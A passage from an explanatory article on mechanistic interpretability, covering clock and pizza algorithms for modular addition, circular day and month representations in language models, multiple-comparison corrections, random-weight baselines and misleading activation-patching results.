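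The same analysis changed the interpretation of another picture, the graph of the network's accuracy during training. The network soon learned its training pairs, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data and then jumped to nearly 100%, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and found that this had begun to improve well before the jump, so the discovery was less sudden than it looks on the graph. The jump came while *weight decay*, a part of training that shrinks the weights, was removing the memorised answers.

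### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks that learn similar circles can use different algorithms. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Both learned almost perfect circles. They concluded that the first network used the method above, which they call the *clock*, and that the second used another, the *pizza*.

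The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both make 6. The midpoints between the numbers in each pair lie in the same direction from the centre, at 0.87 and 0.5 of the radius. The midpoint for 7 + 11, which also makes 6, lies in the opposite direction. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the disc, and the network has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint. This method fails for 0 + 6, because the midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet.

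The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which are easy for an MLP. The two methods also give different scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

In the pizza algorithm, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues plotted this score for every pair of inputs. The score varied with distance in the constant-attention network, but hardly at all in the other. On a scale where 0 means that distance fully determines the score, the constant-attention network was at 0.17 and the other at 0.85.

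Another test compared how the output responds to tiny changes in each input's embedding. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the same change to either should have the same effect. The similarity between the two responses was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the other network.

The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when all but one circle was removed from its embeddings. It got every sum wrong at certain distances between the inputs, as expected if it uses the pizza algorithm. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, because each circle works at some distances where the others fail. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every sum right.

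Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are two different algorithms. They applied PCA to all the first-layer MLP units that share a frequency in each of the two networks Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock network produced the same filled disc as the pizza network. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly describes both networks with one abstract method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions.

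However, when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the test with tiny changes to the embeddings, they found a "very strong" statistical difference between the two designs, even though some individual networks overlapped. The shared disc is good evidence that the networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it doesn't mean their computations are identical. Whether they count as one algorithm depends partly on how much detail an algorithm should include.

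### Days of the week

Language models also arrange some concepts in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and plotted each group with PCA. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order.

They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so its circles didn't enable it to do these sums.

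To test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find it in the activations at the day's name. They then moved the activations to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer with activations for the other day. When they tried positions throughout the disc in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

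This is good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from patching between different tasks. Inserting activations from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Inserting activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum tended to make it answer 14. The second experiment worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers of 114 as successes. At the position where the model writes its answer, the sum appeared in layer 18, but a probe could not reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25.

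Ablating just 28 neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. These 28 neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. The model therefore has a circle of months but uses different circles to add. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so others may work differently.

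The drawn circle can also suggest that the points between two days mean something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's activations up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving them the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

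Steering around the circle in an early layer also changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smoother changes, but they steered in a late layer, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days of the week are already separate, so this result may not apply to colours or other continuous quantities.

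### Finding patterns by chance

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain appeared to respond. The researchers had tested thousands of small blocks of tissue, and the apparent responses disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment.

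Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent tests is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Someone exploring a visualization makes such comparisons with every glance, usually without counting them. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often this leads to false findings, using synthetic data sets in which they knew which patterns were real. People explored the data in a visualization tool and reported their insights, over 60% of which were false. The rate would be different for data with more real patterns. Checking the insights on new data helped, and so did a statistical correction that counted every comparison, including those that led to no insight.

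A common correction, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, limits the expected share of false findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and accepts that finding and all those before it, where $q$ is the tolerated share. Suppose five charts have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.3. Without a correction, four pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With $q = 0.05$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first three pass.

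Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, rewarded people for being cautious when they judged many charts at once. Participants still controlled false discoveries less well than this procedure, but some ways of drawing the uncertainty helped. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, proposed building such corrections into the tools themselves, so that users wouldn't have to keep count. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) recommends developing such methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. Testing 10,000 neurons at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms even if no neuron had the property being tested.

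The *line-up protocol*, which Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009, uses a person's visual judgment as a statistical test. A computer hides the real plot among 19 plots of data without the pattern, and someone who hasn't seen the real plot picks the one that stands out. A random guess would be right 5% of the time. The 19 other plots need the same processing as the real one. For a t-SNE map, that means running t-SNE on data without clusters, so that any false clumps t-SNE creates appear in all 20 plots.

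For the days of the week, a short calculation can replace the line-up. If the starting point and direction don't matter, seven points around a centre have $6!/2 = 360$ possible orders. If all were equally likely, calendar order would appear by chance in 1 plot out of 360, or in at most about 1% of searches through four PCA plots. For 12 months, there are almost 20 million orders. The order in these circles is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, but the model might not add by moving around them.

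### Networks with random weights

Patterns can also come from the method or the input data instead of anything the network learned, as with the patterns for random directions in BERT and the world map drawn from simple word embeddings. Researchers can check for this with a network that has random weights, as in several experiments described earlier.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels of a photograph that supposedly matter most to an image network's answer. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output. Some kinds of map changed quickly, as they should. Others, such as those from a method called guided backpropagation, barely changed even after several layers had been randomised. These maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. They showed the outline of a bird whether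 or not the network could still recognise one, so a convincing map could reflect the photograph more than anything the network had learned.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automated tests rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text itself has structure, and a random network still gives different vectors to different words, so an autoencoder can find an easily labeled feature for one word. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. There is better evidence of learning for features with specific effects on a trained model's output, such as the one for Arabic script.

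The number of random networks limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 random networks, the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, however far the trained network outscores them. A researcher who tests several patterns and corrects for multiple comparisons will need many more random networks.

### When interventions mislead

Causal experiments need controls too, especially when researchers search for the direction to patch. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A network with three units is enough to show this:

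$$u_1 = x, \qquad u_2 = 0, \qquad u_3 = x, \qquad y = 2u_2 + u_3$$

The first unit tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third contributes to the output. For the input 1, the units have values (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with the input 5. The units in that run are (5, 0, 5), so the first two add up to 5 instead of 1. The patch spreads the difference of 4 equally over both units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The patch changes the output only by activating a dormant unit, but the result could suggest that the network stores the input along this direction and reads it from there. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in language models. They recommend repeating the patch with only the part of the direction that can affect the output.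 Here that part is the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. Several of them had helped develop a method for finding such directions. They showed that sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the check may reject good results. They also attributed the cases in language models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The three-unit example still proves that a successful patch can mislead, so the dispute is about how often this happens and how to detect it. Feucht and colleagues used this direction-finding method to find where Llama adds, which makes their separate ablation of the 28 neurons more valuable.

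An intervention can also produce a correct result that doesn't answer the researcher's question. *Causal tracing* uses activation patching to look for where a model recalls a fact, by corrupting the subject of a sentence and then restoring original activations. Researchers had used the results to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that a layer's tracing results were almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would work, and that knowing only which layer was edited was far more useful. Tracing finds where restoring information is enough to recover the fact, but an edit elsewhere can succeed if it overrides that information.

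Recent papers recommend controls that test whether an effect is specific. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined claims about how three small language models explain their own answers. In one test, copying a whole component from another run changed the measured output, but a control for the particular variable the component seemed to carry found an effect indistinguishable from zero (−0.002, interval −0.041 to 0.022). None of the three models met the full standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns against relying on a single estimate of a circuit, which can be unstable. Researchers can repeat the search on other samples of prompts and report which components keep appearing.

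These standards are still far from routine. Barez and colleagues list selected examples and missing baselines among the field's persistent problems, and propose judging every method by the same five criteria, including stability and causal validity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. No family meets all three requirements, and attention meets none. That rating is fair for an attention diagram offered as an explanation by itself, but too harsh for the research on induction heads, which used the pattern in the diagrams to choose which heads to ablate. The ablations could have shown that removing those heads made no difference.
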